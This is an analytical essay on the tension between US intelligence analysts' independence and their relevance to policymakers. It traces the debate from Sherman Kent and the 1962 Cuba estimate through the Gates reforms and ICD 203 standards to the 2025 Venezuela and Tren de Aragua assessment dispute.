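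After the crisis, Kent asked Charles Bohlen, Llewellyn Thompson, George Kennan and Foy Kohler what they had thought beforehand. All four had served as ambassadors in Moscow, and Kent considered them the president's most important advisers on the Soviet Union. They all said they had believed the estimate. They had no reason to invent an embarrassing answer, so this is good evidence that they agreed with the analysts. It doesn't show whether the analysts had adopted the advisers' view, the advisers had adopted the analysts', or both had drawn the same conclusion from the same history.

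Kent's account of hardening fits the longer record better than it fits this paper, which was only twenty-five days old when the U-2 found the missiles. The earlier Caribbean estimate already contained the assumption that Moscow would not take such a risk. On 1 August the agencies judged it unlikely that the Soviets would station combat units of any kind in Cuba. By the end of that month, the photographs implied that 1,500 to 2,000 foreign troops might be needed to man the air defences, but the analysts still expected the Soviets to be cautious.

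The record supports Kent's diagnosis more than Brown's, but it also raises a problem for Kent's 1949 book. Kent had feared that analysts would fall in behind a superior who had made up his mind. In 1962 the analysts showed the independence he had wanted by telling McCone, their superior, that they disagreed with him, and they were wrong. A separate organisation could protect them from pressure, but it didn't change the assumptions they shared with everyone else who had studied the Soviet Union.

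Kent doubted that anyone could do much about this. Davis was more hopeful and suggested several techniques, including appointing someone to argue McCone's side from the available evidence and asking what would follow for the United States if the unlikely deployment had already begun. Arguing McCone's side might have brought the Indonesian submarines into the discussion, and asking about the consequences would have brought the analysts closer to Kendall's question about what their readers could do. Neither technique would necessarily have changed the forecast, but even a one-in-ten chance of nuclear missiles might have justified a flight over San Cristóbal in late September, when there was evidence there to photograph.

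## How close CIA analysts came to policymakers, from the 1950s on

Between the 1950s and the 1990s, CIA analysts drifted away from policymakers and then moved part of the way back. This history is a much longer test of the two views than Bogotá or Cuba. Most of this account comes from Davis, who warns that generalizations about a whole decade have many exceptions.

### From Eisenhower to Nixon

President Eisenhower discussed foreign policy at regular meetings of the National Security Council (NSC), and the briefing books for those meetings usually included the CIA's estimates or took account of them. Officials therefore had good reason to learn the analysts' views before these meetings and to tell the analysts what they knew. Personal ties also helped. The director of the CIA and the secretary of state were brothers, Allen and John Foster Dulles. For part of the 1950s, the head of CIA analysis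 shared a car to work with the director of the State Department's policy planning staff, whom he had known at Harvard Law School. This arrangement was close to what Kent had recommended in 1949, a separate organisation whose members knew their readers well, but it depended on a president who liked scheduled meetings.

President Kennedy worked more informally, and analysis often reached him too late to matter. Ray Cline, who ran CIA analysis for part of the 1960s, explained the change at a staff meeting that Davis attended in 1963. He said policymaking under Eisenhower was like American football, where the team stops before each play and could call a play for the analysts. Under Kennedy it was like basketball, with everyone in constant motion. (Cline later remembered making the point but not the metaphor.) In the same years the CIA moved its headquarters from central Washington to the Virginia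 suburbs, which made casual contact with policymakers harder.

President Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, were hostile to the CIA's analysts and often ignored them. When Kissinger became secretary of state, he thought no better of his own department's analysts and did not listen to them either, although they were much closer to him on the organisation chart.

The CIA's analysts became more specialised and more satisfied with their own work. Most of them didn't think the lack of guidance was a serious obstacle, because they assumed that good papers would find readers. Davis calls this the "to whom it may concern" approach. They still received many requests, though often from the wrong people. Russell Jack Smith, who took over from Cline in 1966, found analysts spending months on a question because a junior officer at the State Department had asked it, according to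 an obituary in the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* (2009). He set up a review of such requests and had his managers practise saying "no" in unison at staff meetings. Kent had warned that small questions would take up analysts' time if they worked inside policy offices, but this still happened after the analysts moved to Virginia.

### Kent's retreat from guidance

Kent had once wanted analysts to be present at policy discussions. In a 1948 letter to the CIA's director, quoted in Kerbel and Olcott's *Synthesizing with Clients, Not Analyzing for Customers*, he warned that the agency's analytical office would suffer from a lack of "close, confidential, and friendly guidance". He proposed that one of the office's officers take part in the NSC staff's discussions.

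By the end of his career, Kent put much more weight on independence from policymakers. In his draft memoirs, he seemed proud that he had never bothered to learn where the main policymakers stood on the questions his office's estimates covered. He told a colleague that analysts who "go downtown" would turn into policy advocates and "begin to serve power rather than truth". His belief that analysts and officials had thought too much alike about Cuba may have contributed to this change.

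Kent's last published words on the subject come from a talk he gave in London in 1966. He imagined a good fairy granting intelligence officers three wishes: to know everything, to be believed, and to influence policy for the good. He thought officers often put influence first, and that policymakers then came to hear them as one more voice arguing for a policy, "and an unwanted one at that". If officers tried first to know and to be believed, he thought, they might with luck gain influence too. He headed the passage "Truth Before Power" and did not mention guidance.

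Kent was probably right that an adviser known to want a particular outcome will lose credibility. But he left out the danger he had illustrated in 1949 with the wine barrels at Algiers. Analysts can know a great deal and be believed, and still fail to answer the question their reader needs to settle.

Some of Kent's colleagues resisted him. Cline wanted more short memorandums that met officials' immediate needs, even if Kent's estimates suffered. Chester Cooper, who had been Kent's deputy in 1962, left to work for Cline in a new post devoted to supporting policymakers, largely because he disagreed with Kent about relations with them. Apparently neither man knew Kendall's review directly. They had reached part of his position from their own experience, which lends it some support. But Davis believes that most analysts and managers of the 1960s and 1970s sided with Kent.

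### The Gates reforms

Robert Gates served on the NSC staff in the 1970s, where he saw which papers policymakers appreciated and which they scorned. He ran CIA analysis from 1982 to 1986 and complained that his staff understood how foreign governments worked but not how Washington did. He thought an assessment should at least state what its main judgments implied for American policy. Preferably, it would also identify an opportunity or a threat facing the officials who would read it. He argued that analysts could do this only if they were "down in the trenches with the policymakers" and knew what the United States was trying to achieve.

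Many analysts resisted because they wanted to go on doing what they had trained for, and others objected on principle. Gates and the CIA's director, William Casey, had commissioned the course that Davis taught, and the experienced analysts who took it regularly cited Kent as a reason to keep their distance from policymakers. They were referring to Kent's views in the 1960s. In 1949 he had written that intelligence "cannot serve if it does not know the doer's mind", a line that supported Gates's position. Davis suspects that most analysts knew Kent's ideas more from conversation than from his book.

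Davis reports that by 1991 analysts were writing many more memorandums at officials' request, and briefing and talking to officials much more often. The CIA had also set up centres for counterterrorism and counternarcotics, where analysts worked beside the officers who ran operations. One senior NSC official praised the analysts' support in 1989 and 1990, though he added that he had made a considerable effort himself. Davis gives no figures, and he had a stake in the reforms because he taught Gates's course. As a supporter he had little reason to invent failures, though, and he says that analysts still did not widely point out which parts of a foreign situation the United States could influence, which is what Kendall had most wanted.

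In 1991 President George H. W. Bush nominated Gates as CIA director, and several former and serving analysts told the Senate that he had slanted analysis of the Soviet Union to suit Casey. Melvin Goodman, a former Soviet specialist, criticised a 1985 paper that made a case for Soviet involvement in the shooting of Pope John Paul II. Harold Ford, who had written the admiring tribute to Kent, also testified against Gates. Gates denied the charge, saying he had pressed analysts for better work, not for particular conclusions, and the Senate confirmed him.

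Gates thought analysts could slant their work against a policy as well as towards it. Alexander Haig, President Reagan's first secretary of state, had said that the Soviets were behind international terrorism. According to Gates, whom Schmitt quotes in *Truth to Power?*, the analysts set out to prove Haig wrong, and their early drafts left out extensive and well-documented Soviet support for terrorist groups. Davis (2003), in *Tensions in Analyst-Policymaker Relations*, defines politicized analysis to include both deliberate distortion for or against a policy and distortion through conspicuously careless work. He adds that a manager who tightens standards on a sensitive paper is rarely politicizing it. That seems fair if the manager is equally strict with papers he likes, but an analyst who sees only his own paper cannot tell whether he is.

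### Opportunity analysis

The kind of writing that Gates encouraged became known as opportunity analysis, in which analysts point out where their own government could act to reduce a threat or gain an advantage. Roy Godson, who coordinated a group of intelligence scholars, promoted it in the 1980s, and Davis considers it a revival of Kendall's doctrine. Officials like it because they have to respond to the events they read about.

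Opportunity analysis differs from recommending a policy. Suppose a small country will probably let a rival's navy use its main port. In an ordinary assessment, the analyst gives the odds and the reasons. In an opportunity analysis, he adds that the country has a large debt due in June, that an American loan guarantee would probably persuade its government to put off the deal, and that the guarantee would anger a neighbour allied with the United States. A recommendation would add only that the United States should guarantee the loan. But to recommend that, the analyst must decide how much money and how much of the ally's goodwill the port is worth, which he cannot determine from his knowledge of the country.

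Davis draws the line in the same place. In what he calls action analysis, analysts identify plausible steps and assess their costs and benefits, and policymakers choose among them and take responsibility. But an analyst who mentions only the loan guarantee comes close to recommending it, so he should also say what would happen if Washington did nothing.

Kerbel and Olcott retell an exchange in which an intelligence official moved from analysis to policy advice. Thomas Fingar, then at the State Department, had briefed Secretary of State Madeleine Albright on a country in the Middle East, and she asked what she should do. He replied that he was an analyst and didn't do policy. She said that she didn't do analysis, and asked again. When he objected that he knew too little about her objectives and the wider policy, she told him that she respected his judgment and wanted to hear it, though she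 might not follow it. Fingar then explained how he thought she should look at the problem and suggested a course of action. His explanation was the kind of help Gates wanted from analysts, but his suggestion was a policy recommendation, and by his own account he lacked some of the knowledge he needed to make it.

### The later case for closeness

In 2010, Kerbel and Olcott proposed making conversations like this one routine. They wanted analysts to treat officials as clients, as a lawyer or financial adviser does. The analyst would first ask the official what he wanted to achieve, as a librarian questions a reader whose first request may not be what he needs. The analyst would then help adjust the plan as events changed. They call such an analyst a "synthesist" because he puts knowledge together for a purpose instead of only taking events apart.

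Kerbel and Olcott's best evidence is a complaint that official reviewers repeated for thirty years. In 1966 a CIA inspector found that nobody had defined what the government needed from intelligence, so the agencies collected everything just in case. Reviewers made similar criticisms in 1971 and 1976, and in 1996 a commission was still urging that intelligence "must be closer to those it serves". Kerbel and Olcott add that most analytic offices kept secret how many people used their papers and for what purpose, if they knew at all.

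Both analysts and policy officials were wary of analysts getting too close to policymakers. Gomez (2023) reports in *Intelligence and Policymaking* that many policy officials in the 1950s did not want analysts exploring policy options, because the officials thought that anyone with a policy in mind would pick the facts to support it.

Kerbel and Olcott openly acknowledge that the client model also constrains the synthesist, who has to accept the client's goal, at some level, as legitimate and desirable. He can argue strenuously about how to reach it, but if he thinks the goal is wrong and cannot change the client's mind, he must be ready to give up his access. They also say that whether information is "objectively true" matters less than whether the analyst's use of it has value. Kendall had not gone that far, since a contingent prediction still has to get the causes right.

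A year earlier, in the CIA's journal, Olcott had given a better argument for judging analysis by its use. He compared Kent and Kendall with George Pettee, another academic, whose wartime office picked industrial targets for Allied bombers. Pettee later studied the surveys of what the bombing had achieved. He and his colleagues had been roughly right about how much steel Germany made and how much oil it used, but many of their recommendations worked badly because the analysts had misunderstood what the figures meant for the German war effort. Olcott concludes that the final measure of an analyst is "utility and result", and quotes Pettee's prediction that officials would trust intelligence in proportion to its "batting average". Applying that standard requires someone to track how analysis turns out, and on Kerbel and Olcott's own evidence hardly anyone at the agencies did.

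Schmitt argues that separation did not produce the objectivity Kent expected. During the Cold War the CIA gained prestige by correcting the Pentagon's estimates of Soviet forces, which gave it an interest in disagreeing with the Pentagon. Analysts anywhere also tend to defend judgments they have published. Separation also encouraged CIA analysts to leave out American behaviour. Whether the Shah of Iran would fall in the 1970s depended partly on what Washington did, but analysts did not think it was their job to consider possible American decisions. Schmitt would put intelligence officers in policy offices, have analysts and policymakers prepare estimates together, and let teams with different bosses compete. He points to a long and embarrassing series of surprises, from Korea in 1950 to Kuwait in 1990, but he has no comparable record for analysts who worked closely with policymakers, so he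 cannot show that separation was to blame.

Brown sums up this group's priorities: "Independence is desirable and objectivity is necessary, but relevance is mandatory." He wants officials to think of the intelligence officer himself, rather than the paper he writes, as the product.

Gomez offers the most detailed plan, written for fp21, an organisation that promotes the use of evidence in American foreign policy. He would station analysts permanently in policy offices, where they would sit next to the officials and attend the daily meetings. Their home agencies would still evaluate them, manage their careers and eventually rotate them to other posts. Other analysts would remain at the agencies to do long-range research and review the embedded analysts' work.

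The plan takes control of an analyst's career away from the official he advises, which deals with the most obvious way that official could slant the analyst's work. It does less about Kent's other worries. Gomez expects embedded analysts to help with talking points and option papers, and Kent had predicted that policy offices would use up their analysts' time on such tasks. An analyst who sits with the same colleagues every day may also come to share their "line" even when his promotion isn't at risk.

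### What distance protects

Davis supported closer ties, but he also listed what the country would lose if analysts became extensions of the policy staffs. One loss would be specialists with the time to study subjects before they become important. His examples in 1991 were ethnic groups in the Soviet Union and the Persian Gulf. An analyst who studies an obscure minority for ten years may not help any official until there is a crisis, and a manager who judged analysts by how much they had helped lately would probably have reassigned him before then.

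The government would also have fewer people whose main interest is how foreign governments work and who are committed to raising facts that could complicate a policy. Finally, officials competing for the president's attention would lose a common source of information. If each department relied on its own analysts, the president would have to settle disputes about the facts as well as what to do. Davis's concern for the trust of Congress supports the same conclusion.

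Political pressure, the traditional reason for keeping analysts at a distance from policymakers, has not gone away. The Intercept (2024) describes a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, whose interviewees gave almost a dozen examples of attempts by President Trump and his officials to influence intelligence during his first term, including on Russian interference in elections and the SolarWinds computer hack. One former intelligence official said that the "culture of fear was real". These accounts are the memories of people who felt the pressure, but they are specific and support Kent's view of how officials behave. They offer less support for distance as a remedy, because the CIA was already a separate agency.

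### Davis's attempt to combine the two

In his 1991 article Davis argued that an analyst could remain a scholar and still play "cameo roles" in policymaking. The CIA already lent analysts to policy offices for a year or two, and Davis suggested lending them for a week or even a day when an office needed their knowledge to draft a policy or carry it out. Both sides would have to make sure nobody presented this work as an intelligence assessment.

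In 2003 he proposed a weekly routine called "1-3-1" for subjects on which analysts and officials disagreed. Once a week the analysts would publish their overall judgment. Several times a week they would set that judgment aside and write about dangers and opportunities the United States could act on. Once a week they would change the question, for example by describing what they would expect to see if an unlikely development were becoming more likely.

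Davis had noticed that analysts and officials read the same odds differently. An analyst who calls an event unlikely usually means it has about a one-in-four chance, and is ready to move on. An official who badly wants or fears the event may think that chance justifies more work. Under the weekly routine, the analyst could help with that work without overstating the odds.

The routine also suits the two standards, because a manager could score the weekly judgment for accuracy and ask officials how much the other papers had helped them. But the same analysts might write everything, and after three days of looking for ways to make a policy succeed, they may find it harder to write that it will probably fail. Giving the weekly judgment to different people would help, but it would require more staff.

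### Evidence on accuracy and use

Pothoven, Rietjens and de Werd (2022), in *Producer-client paradigms for defense intelligence*, quote what Stephen Marrin calls the proximity hypothesis: the closer analysts work to policymakers, the more influence they have and the less accurate they are. Testing this would require scoring similar forecasts by analysts working at different distances from policymakers, and finding out how often each group's work changed a decision. Neither side in the argument seems to have such a study.

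They have a good deal of testimony instead. Gomez cites interviews from 1977 in which most producers and consumers wanted close cooperation, and a CIA-sponsored seminar in 1994 whose report called closeness "the new orthodoxy". He also cites a 2023 survey in which policymakers were highly satisfied with intelligence and more than 73 per cent used it daily. This is decent evidence of what producers and consumers prefer, but policymakers may be satisfied with bad forecasts. Britain might offer a comparison. Lamanna (2011) writes in *Theoretical Reasons for Variations in the Intelligence-Policymaking Distance in the United States* that scholars have observed that analysts and policymakers are much closer there than in America. But the two political systems differ in other ways, and the closeness of British analysts to policymakers does not show whether they are right more often.

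The Senate Intelligence Committee came closer to observing an effect in 2004. Schmitt quotes its finding that "probing questions" from Bush administration officials about Iraq's ties to terrorism had "actually improved" the CIA's work. None of the analysts the committee interviewed called the questions unreasonable. Some said they had gone back to the reporting because of the questions and found information they had overlooked.

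An example with invented numbers shows why this finding should not settle the matter. Suppose analysts write a hundred papers on whether various groups have ties to a hostile government. Fifty reach the conclusion officials want and fifty reach the opposite, with ten wrong papers in each group. Officials question only the fifty they dislike. The analysts look again, find five of the ten mistakes and reverse those conclusions. This improves the work by cutting the number of wrong papers from twenty to fifteen. But the analysts now report 55 welcome conclusions and 45 unwelcome ones, when the correct split is fifty of each. The work as a whole now leans towards the policy, even though every question was reasonable and every correction was right. The officials could have avoided this by questioning the papers they liked just as hard.

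A dispute at US Central Command, which ran the American campaign in Iraq and Syria, is perhaps the closest thing to a test of Gomez's plan. Critics accused the command's intelligence leaders of pressing Defense Intelligence Agency analysts working there for a more positive account of the campaign. Pothoven and colleagues report that an inspector general found no systematic or intentional distortion by those leaders. But some analysts had censored themselves by not trying to submit assessments they believed would conflict with what their leaders wanted to hear. Comparing drafts with final papers would not reveal this self-censorship, because the analysts never drafted those assessments.

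Gomez's plan would at least let managers check whether working in a policy office biases analysts. His embedded analysts would have colleagues back at the agency who followed the same countries, and both groups could privately forecast the same events before seeing each other's answers. If the embedded analysts were regularly more hopeful than their colleagues about their office's policies, and were wrong more often, their managers would find out within a few years.

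## The US analytic standards and the Venezuela assessment of 2025

US intelligence agencies review their analysts' work mainly by checking how the analysts did it, using the standards in Intelligence Community Directive 203. Most of these standards reflect Kent's concerns, and a few reflect Kendall's.

The directive followed two failures by US intelligence agencies. They did not prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001, and in 2002 they wrongly judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. In 2004 Congress passed a law creating the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to oversee the agencies. According to ODNI's *Objectivity*, the law also required the office to make someone responsible for ensuring that finished intelligence was timely, objective, independent of political considerations, drawn from all available sources and produced with sound tradecraft.

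The directive now in force is ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which replaced a 2007 version. ODNI later amended it to require annual training and to strengthen the position of its analytic ombuds, an official who hears analysts' complaints about bias. The ombuds amendment is dated January 2022 but cites a memorandum from that August, so one of the dates is presumably a misprint. ODNI's list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still included the directive in April 2026.

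### Thirteen requirements

The directive sets five general standards, and the fifth is to follow nine tradecraft standards. This table lists the first four general standards, then the nine tradecraft standards, and what each one mainly tests.

| Requirement | What analysts must do | Mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| Objectivity | Notice their own assumptions and consider contrary information | Procedure |
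| Political independence | Keep any preference for a policy out of their judgments | Independence |
| Timeliness | Deliver while customers can still act | Relevance |
| All available sources | Use all relevant information and identify gaps | Procedure |
| Sourcing | Describe how good and how credible the sources are | Procedure |
| Uncertainty | State how likely a judgment is and explain the doubts | Procedure |
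| Assumptions | Separate evidence from assumptions and judgments | Procedure |
| Alternatives | Assess other plausible explanations and outcomes | Procedure |
| Customer relevance | Address implications and factors affecting opportunities for action | Relevance |
| Argument | Reason clearly and consistently | Procedure |
| Change | Explain how judgments differ from earlier ones | Procedure |
| Accuracy | Make the most accurate judgments the information allows | Accuracy |
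| Visuals | Use maps, charts and images where they help | Procedure |

Nine of the thirteen standards concern procedure and only one concerns accuracy. That one requires the most accurate judgment possible "based on the information available and known information gaps", so an analyst can comply and still be wrong. But it forbids analysts to avoid difficult judgments to protect themselves, which Kent had also condemned. They must state the likelihood, timing and nature of an outcome clearly enough for someone to check the judgment later.

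Kent would have recognised most of the list. The sourcing rule is meant to prevent the kind of mistake that put about fifty non-existent airfields on a map. The rule on uncertainty gives words of probability fixed meanings, which Kent's colleagues had lacked. "Unlikely" now means 20 to 45 per cent, "likely" means 55 to 80, and "very likely" means 80 to 95. These bands are still too wide for some decisions. Suppose a precaution costs $30 million and would prevent a loss of $100 million. It is worth taking if the chance of the loss is above 30 per cent, but an official who reads only "unlikely" cannot tell whether the chance is above or below that.

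Analysts must also distinguish likelihood from confidence, which depends on how good their evidence is. A coin toss and an election in a country nobody has studied might both get even odds, but analysts should be confident only in the odds for the coin. They must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

The rule on customer relevance is in line with Kendall's position and may reflect his influence. Analysts should discuss "factors affecting opportunities for action", which are close to the factors in his contingent predictions. But they can satisfy the rule by naming a factor, without the harder work of estimating what would happen if the United States acted on it. ODNI adds that the agencies do not make policy recommendations.

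The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* complains that relevance is only fifth of the nine tradecraft standards, on page six of eight, so some analysts may conclude that it isn't a primary concern. This argument is weak because the directive doesn't rank its standards. A stronger objection is that analysts must explain how a judgment could be wrong but not how their own government could change the outcome.

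### Scoring a report before the outcome is known

With a procedural standard, a reviewer can judge a report on the day it appears by checking whether the analysts described their sources, stated their assumptions and considered other explanations, even if nobody will know for ten years whether the report was right. ODNI evaluates hundreds of finished reports from all the agencies this way, and each agency must also run its own reviews.

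Scoring accuracy takes much longer. Suppose one analyst's "likely" judgments come true 70 per cent of the time and another's 60 per cent. After a hundred judgments each, their expected totals differ by ten, but luck typically moves each total by about five. Analysts who make ten such judgments a year would need a decade to build even this somewhat imprecise record, and most would have changed jobs by then.

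A reviewer applying the directive to the Cuba estimate of 1962 would have asked for the odds that Moscow would put missiles in Cuba, and what would follow if the analysts were wrong about how Moscow expected Washington to react. He would also have insisted on alternatives, because the directive calls them particularly important when an improbable event could have a large effect. But he might still have approved the conclusion if he shared the analysts' assumptions.

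The tradecraft standard therefore works only if reviewers can apply the criteria consistently, the criteria capture good reasoning, and good reasoning makes analysts right more often. *Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019) tested whether reviewers are consistent. Fifteen raters used a rubric based on the directive to score the reasoning in 64 reports on hypothetical intelligence problems. The researchers calculated how much of the variation in scores came from differences between the reports rather than disagreement among the raters.

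Individual ratings had poor reliability, even though the raters had trained and practised scoring to a common standard. Ratings averaged across groups had good to excellent reliability. Marcoci and colleagues recommend at least three raters for each report, and expect real problems to be harder to score than their invented ones.

Averaging helps because one rater's harshness partly cancels another's leniency. If a single rating has reliability r, the average of k ratings has a reliability of

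k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

With an illustrative r of 0.4, the average score of three raters has a reliability of 1.2 / 1.8, or about 0.67, and that of ten raters has a reliability of 4 / 4.6, or about 0.87. The formula assumes that the raters' errors are independent. If all the raters favor long source notes, averaging doesn't remove that shared bias, and the result is a very reliable measure of how long the notes are.

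Agreement among raters also does not show that high-scoring reports are more often right, a question Marcoci and colleagues left to later research. To test this directly, researchers could take old reports with clear forecasts, have them scored by several raters who do not know what happened, and compare the scores with the outcomes. They would have to compare reports on the same question, because an easy question makes it easier both to argue well and to be right.

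The National Intelligence University (2024), which trains US intelligence officers, says some critics find the standards too elementary to contribute much to good analysis. It concludes that most people on both sides consider the directive better than what came before, and that it raises "the collective floor, if not the shared ceiling". That is plausible, since an analyst can use a checklist to find a missing source more easily than to come up with an original idea. But the conclusion reflects professional opinion, not a measured gain in accuracy.

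### What analysts found about Tren de Aragua

In 2025, a dispute over an assessment by the National Intelligence Council (NIC) tested the requirement of political independence. The NIC, a successor to Kent's estimates office, reports to ODNI and combines the views of the intelligence agencies. The White House had asked about ties between the government of Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro and Tren de Aragua, a gang that began in a Venezuelan prison and spread abroad.

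The White House wanted the answer while it was preparing to use the Alien Enemies Act, a 1798 law that lets the government remove citizens of a country at war with the United States or invading it. The law appears to require a link to a foreign state. Savage, Barnes and Haberman reported the sequence of events in the *New York Times* in May 2025. The council delivered its assessment on 26 February and found that Maduro's government did not control the gang. On 15 March President Trump declared that the gang was attacking the United States partly "at the direction, clandestine or otherwise, of the Maduro regime". The US government then flew several planeloads of accused members to a prison in El Salvador.

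By Kendall's standard, the assessment's value depends on whose decision one counts. Trump was free to ignore it, and if no finding would have changed the decision, it had no value to the White House. It could still have been very valuable to judges and members of Congress, who had to decide whether to accept the president's claim.

The National Intelligence Council's *Venezuela* (2025), a partly public revised assessment dated 7 April, describes a gang of small, loosely organised cells, some of which have no direct tie to the leaders and only use the gang's name. The analysts thought the gang was highly unlikely to coordinate migrant smuggling on a large scale. They reported that its leaders had benefited from permissive conditions in Venezuela, and that low-level officials had possibly helped them escape when the government cleared their prison in 2023.

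The analysts concluded that Maduro's government "probably does not have a policy of cooperating with TDA", the gang's initials, and was not directing the gang's movement to the United States or its operations there. The Miami Herald quotes their reasons: Venezuelan police treated the gang as a threat, the government had an uneasy relationship with armed groups in general, and the gang was too decentralised to suggest control from the top.

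The FBI agreed with the main judgment but partly dissented. Its analysts thought some Venezuelan officials helped gang members migrate and used them as proxies to cause disorder abroad. Their evidence came from migrants in custody, and most of the other agencies did not find it credible. *What’s Normal—and What’s Not—About ODNI’s Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment*, by a former intelligence official now at the Washington research institute CSIS, points out that detained migrants had reasons to tell incriminating stories, and that agencies tend to overvalue information they collected themselves.

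The assessment does well on most of the directive's tests. According to CSIS, it devotes half a page to how analysts judged the law enforcement sources, sets out the dissent, and names signs that would change the analysts' minds, such as transfers of weapons to the gang. It does less well on clarity. Under the directive, "probably" means 55 to 80 per cent, which leaves a 20 to 45 per cent chance that Venezuela did have a policy of cooperating. But a reader cannot tell whether "probably" also applies to the second half of the sentence, on directing the gang, which mattered most for the law.

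Analysts also relied on what they had not found. Savage and colleagues report that the analysts would have expected to pick up communications and payments if Venezuela had been coordinating with the gang. How strong that argument is depends on how much the agencies could see. Suppose analysts start with a 30 per cent chance that Venezuela is directing the gang, and would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Detecting nothing then lowers the chance that Venezuela is directing the gang to 0.06 / 0.76, or about 8 per cent. If the chance of detection were only 20 per cent, the same result would lower it only to 0.24 / 0.94, or about 26 per cent. Outsiders can follow the reasoning but can't check the detection rate, because the agencies keep it secret.

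*Citing the 'Deep State,' Trump overhauls the intelligence community* (Myre, 2026) reports that US forces captured Maduro in January 2026 and brought him to New York to face criminal charges. *US strike kills leader of Venezuela's Tren de Aragua gang* (Martinez and Ward, 2026) reports that the White House announced in June that a US strike had killed the gang's leader. Neither event shows who directed the gang in 2025, but witnesses or documents at a trial might provide better evidence.

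### The request to rewrite

The *New York Times* revealed the February assessment on 20 March. Four days later Joe Kent (not to be confused with Sherman Kent), chief of staff to the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told the council to "rethink" it. According to Reuters' *US official's email on gang assessment sparks concern inside intel agencies* (2025), he acknowledged that Venezuela might not have specifically directed the gang's activities, but thought a link between the two was "common sense". He asked for a new assessment by the end of the week.

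On 3 April he wrote that the analysts needed to do some rewriting "so this document is not used against the DNI or POTUS", meaning Gabbard and Trump. He wanted the text to open with the sanctuary that gang leaders enjoyed in Venezuela and to say more about President Biden's border policies, which he blamed for letting gang members into the United States. He added that some people might consider this political, but said it was not.

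Some of these requests were reasonable. Asking analysts to look again at a month-old judgment is normal, as CSIS notes, and new interviews with detained migrants may have given Joe Kent a reason to ask. The gang's leaders had in fact found shelter in Venezuela. Kendall's complaint about the three-mile limit lends some support even to the request about border policy, since a careful study of how American policy affected the gang's spread could have helped officials.

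But Joe Kent told the analysts that border policy had mattered, rather than asking them to find out whether it had, and he gave protecting his superiors politically as a reason for rewriting. The directive forbids analysts to shape their work for "a particular audience, agenda, or policy viewpoint", so a rewrite for that purpose would have broken the rule even if every new sentence had been true. His defenders say he only wanted to show more of what the agencies knew. That could explain the message of 24 March, but it is hard to reconcile with the wording of 3 April.

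Michael Collins, the council's acting chair, agreed to some edits, but the main judgment stayed the same. The revised assessment contradicted Joe Kent's belief that Venezuela was deliberately sending migrants. It found that they left voluntarily to escape political instability and a collapsing economy. Joe Kent was reportedly happy with the assessment and ordered its declassification. ODNI released it on 5 May after a request from the Freedom of the Press Foundation (NPR, 2025), which let the public see that it contradicted the president.

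This is the best evidence in the case for Sherman Kent's separate organisation. Analysts on the White House staff would have found it much harder to keep a judgment that undermined a proclamation their office had already issued. Nobody can know what they would have written, though, and Collins's character may have mattered as much as where he worked.

### What separation could not protect

About a week after the release, Gabbard dismissed Collins and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof, who each had more than twenty-five years' experience in intelligence. According to AP's *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials*, her office said she dismissed them because they opposed Trump, but it gave no examples. The office described the dismissals as part of an effort to end the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence.

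Fox News' *Gabbard Fires ‘Deep State’ Heads of National Intelligence Council* gave the administration's account in more detail. According to that account, whistleblowers had described the council's leaders as "radically opposed to Trump", and Gabbard was moving the council into ODNI's offices to prevent politicization. RealClearWorld's *U.S. Intel* (2025) reports that when news of the revised assessment leaked in April, she complained that the leakers had twisted it to convey "the exact opposite finding". The text her office released two weeks later matched what the press had reported.

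Analysts can slant their work against a policy, as Gates had argued in the 1980s, so Gabbard's charge could have been true. She could have supported it by identifying a source the analysts had misused or an alternative they had ignored. The public evidence suggests otherwise, since the assessment included the FBI's dissent and reported the possibility that Venezuelan officials had helped the gang. CSIS found the accusations against Collins and his deputy "extremely difficult to believe".

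The council was separate from the White House, but it was not independent of the president, who appoints the director of national intelligence. Lippmann had wanted investigators and policymakers to answer to different heads, but in the executive branch both ultimately answer to the president. The ombuds holds no other post in ODNI and handles complaints confidentially, but he too lacks full independence because he reports to one of the director's deputies.

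Separation also gave the analysts no control over how the government used their work. When Venezuelans challenged their removal in court, government lawyers relied on an FBI report and did not submit the council's assessment. The ACLU's *Petitioners-Appellants’ Opposed Motion for Leave to Supplement the Record* (2025) asked the judges to consider both, and the government opposed it. In September 2025 a three-judge appeals panel ruled, with one dissent, that the gang's activities were neither an invasion nor a "predatory incursion" (CBS News). The full court dismissed the case in August 2026 for lack of jurisdiction (Fifth Circuit, 2026), without deciding whether Trump could use the Act (ABC News, *Appeals court dismisses case challenging Alien Enemies Act*, 2026).

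Congress did not penalise the attempted rewrite either. Trump had nominated Joe Kent to lead the National Counterterrorism Center, and Senator Warner's office (2025) states that the Senate Intelligence Committee received copies of Joe Kent's emails in May. The Senate confirmed him in July on a party-line vote.

In February 2026 the administration used the analytic standards as grounds for withdrawing intelligence reports. The CIA (2026) announced that its director, John Ratcliffe, had ordered nineteen reports retracted or substantially revised for poor tradecraft and a lack of political independence. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had chosen them from hundreds it reviewed. The agency published redacted versions of three, and several former officials who read them questioned the reasons for withdrawing them, according to The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the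 Problem*.

One of the nineteen was a 2021 report on women in violent white-supremacist movements. Lawfare's *Pulling Reports Playing Politics* argues that the report's retraction suggests an ulterior motive, because the first Trump administration's counterterrorism strategy had named two of the groups the report discussed. That shows the subject was legitimate, but the report could still have been badly done. Independent raters could provide a better test by scoring the nineteen alongside a random sample of other reports, without knowing which ones the board had chosen. If the nineteen scored no worse than the rest, poor tradecraft would be an unconvincing explanation for the choice. Each report would need at least three raters, because Marcoci and colleagues found individual ratings unreliable.

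Analysts appear to have noticed the pressure. Outside the Beltway's *CIA Concerns* (2026) quotes an *Atlantic* report that, in the CIA ombudsman's annual survey, the number of employees worried about political influence on analysis had risen significantly since Trump's return. The survey is voluntary and unpublished, and the *Atlantic* could not establish how many people answered, so the result does not show how common the worry is. In *What They Want to Hear*, Curlee (2026), a former CIA officer, argues that analysts are learning from firings and lost security clearances to keep silent. If she is right, reviews of finished reports will miss much of the damage, as with the self-censorship at Central Command.

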